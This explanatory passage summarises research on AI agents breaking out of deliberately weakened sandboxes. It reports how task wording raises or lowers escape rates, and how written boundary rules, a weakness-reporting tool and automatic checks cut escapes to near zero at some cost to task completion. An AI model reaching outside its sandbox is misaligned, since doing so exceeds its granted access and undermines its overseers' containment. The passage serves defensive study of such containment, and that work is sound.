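Models reached outside their sandbox far less often when their instructions described it. The researchers named the type of sandbox and added six rules about its boundary, including one to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that this made each of the six models tested 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. For a model that had reached outside in 30% of cases, a reduction in this range would lower the rate to between about 1% and 10%.

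Some instructions also gave the model wide powers on its computer, or asked for a thorough search and an account of everything it had examined. Removing such text lowered the rate by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the cost of failure changed it by at most 6 points. The chance that an agent will use a gap in its sandbox therefore depends partly on the wording of its task, even though the gap is the same for every task.

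The researchers also gave the models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. The models reached outside the sandbox in 0% to 3.7% of cases when they had this tool, the written rules and the automatic check. Two models completed about 9% fewer tasks because of the extra caution, according to the Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents*.

All these percentages come from sandboxes that researchers deliberately weakened, with something useful placed outside, so they don't estimate how often agents leave a properly built sandbox. The written rules are also instructions, and further training can change how well a model follows them. The rules are most useful against gaps nobody has found yet, because closing a known gap works for every model and every task.
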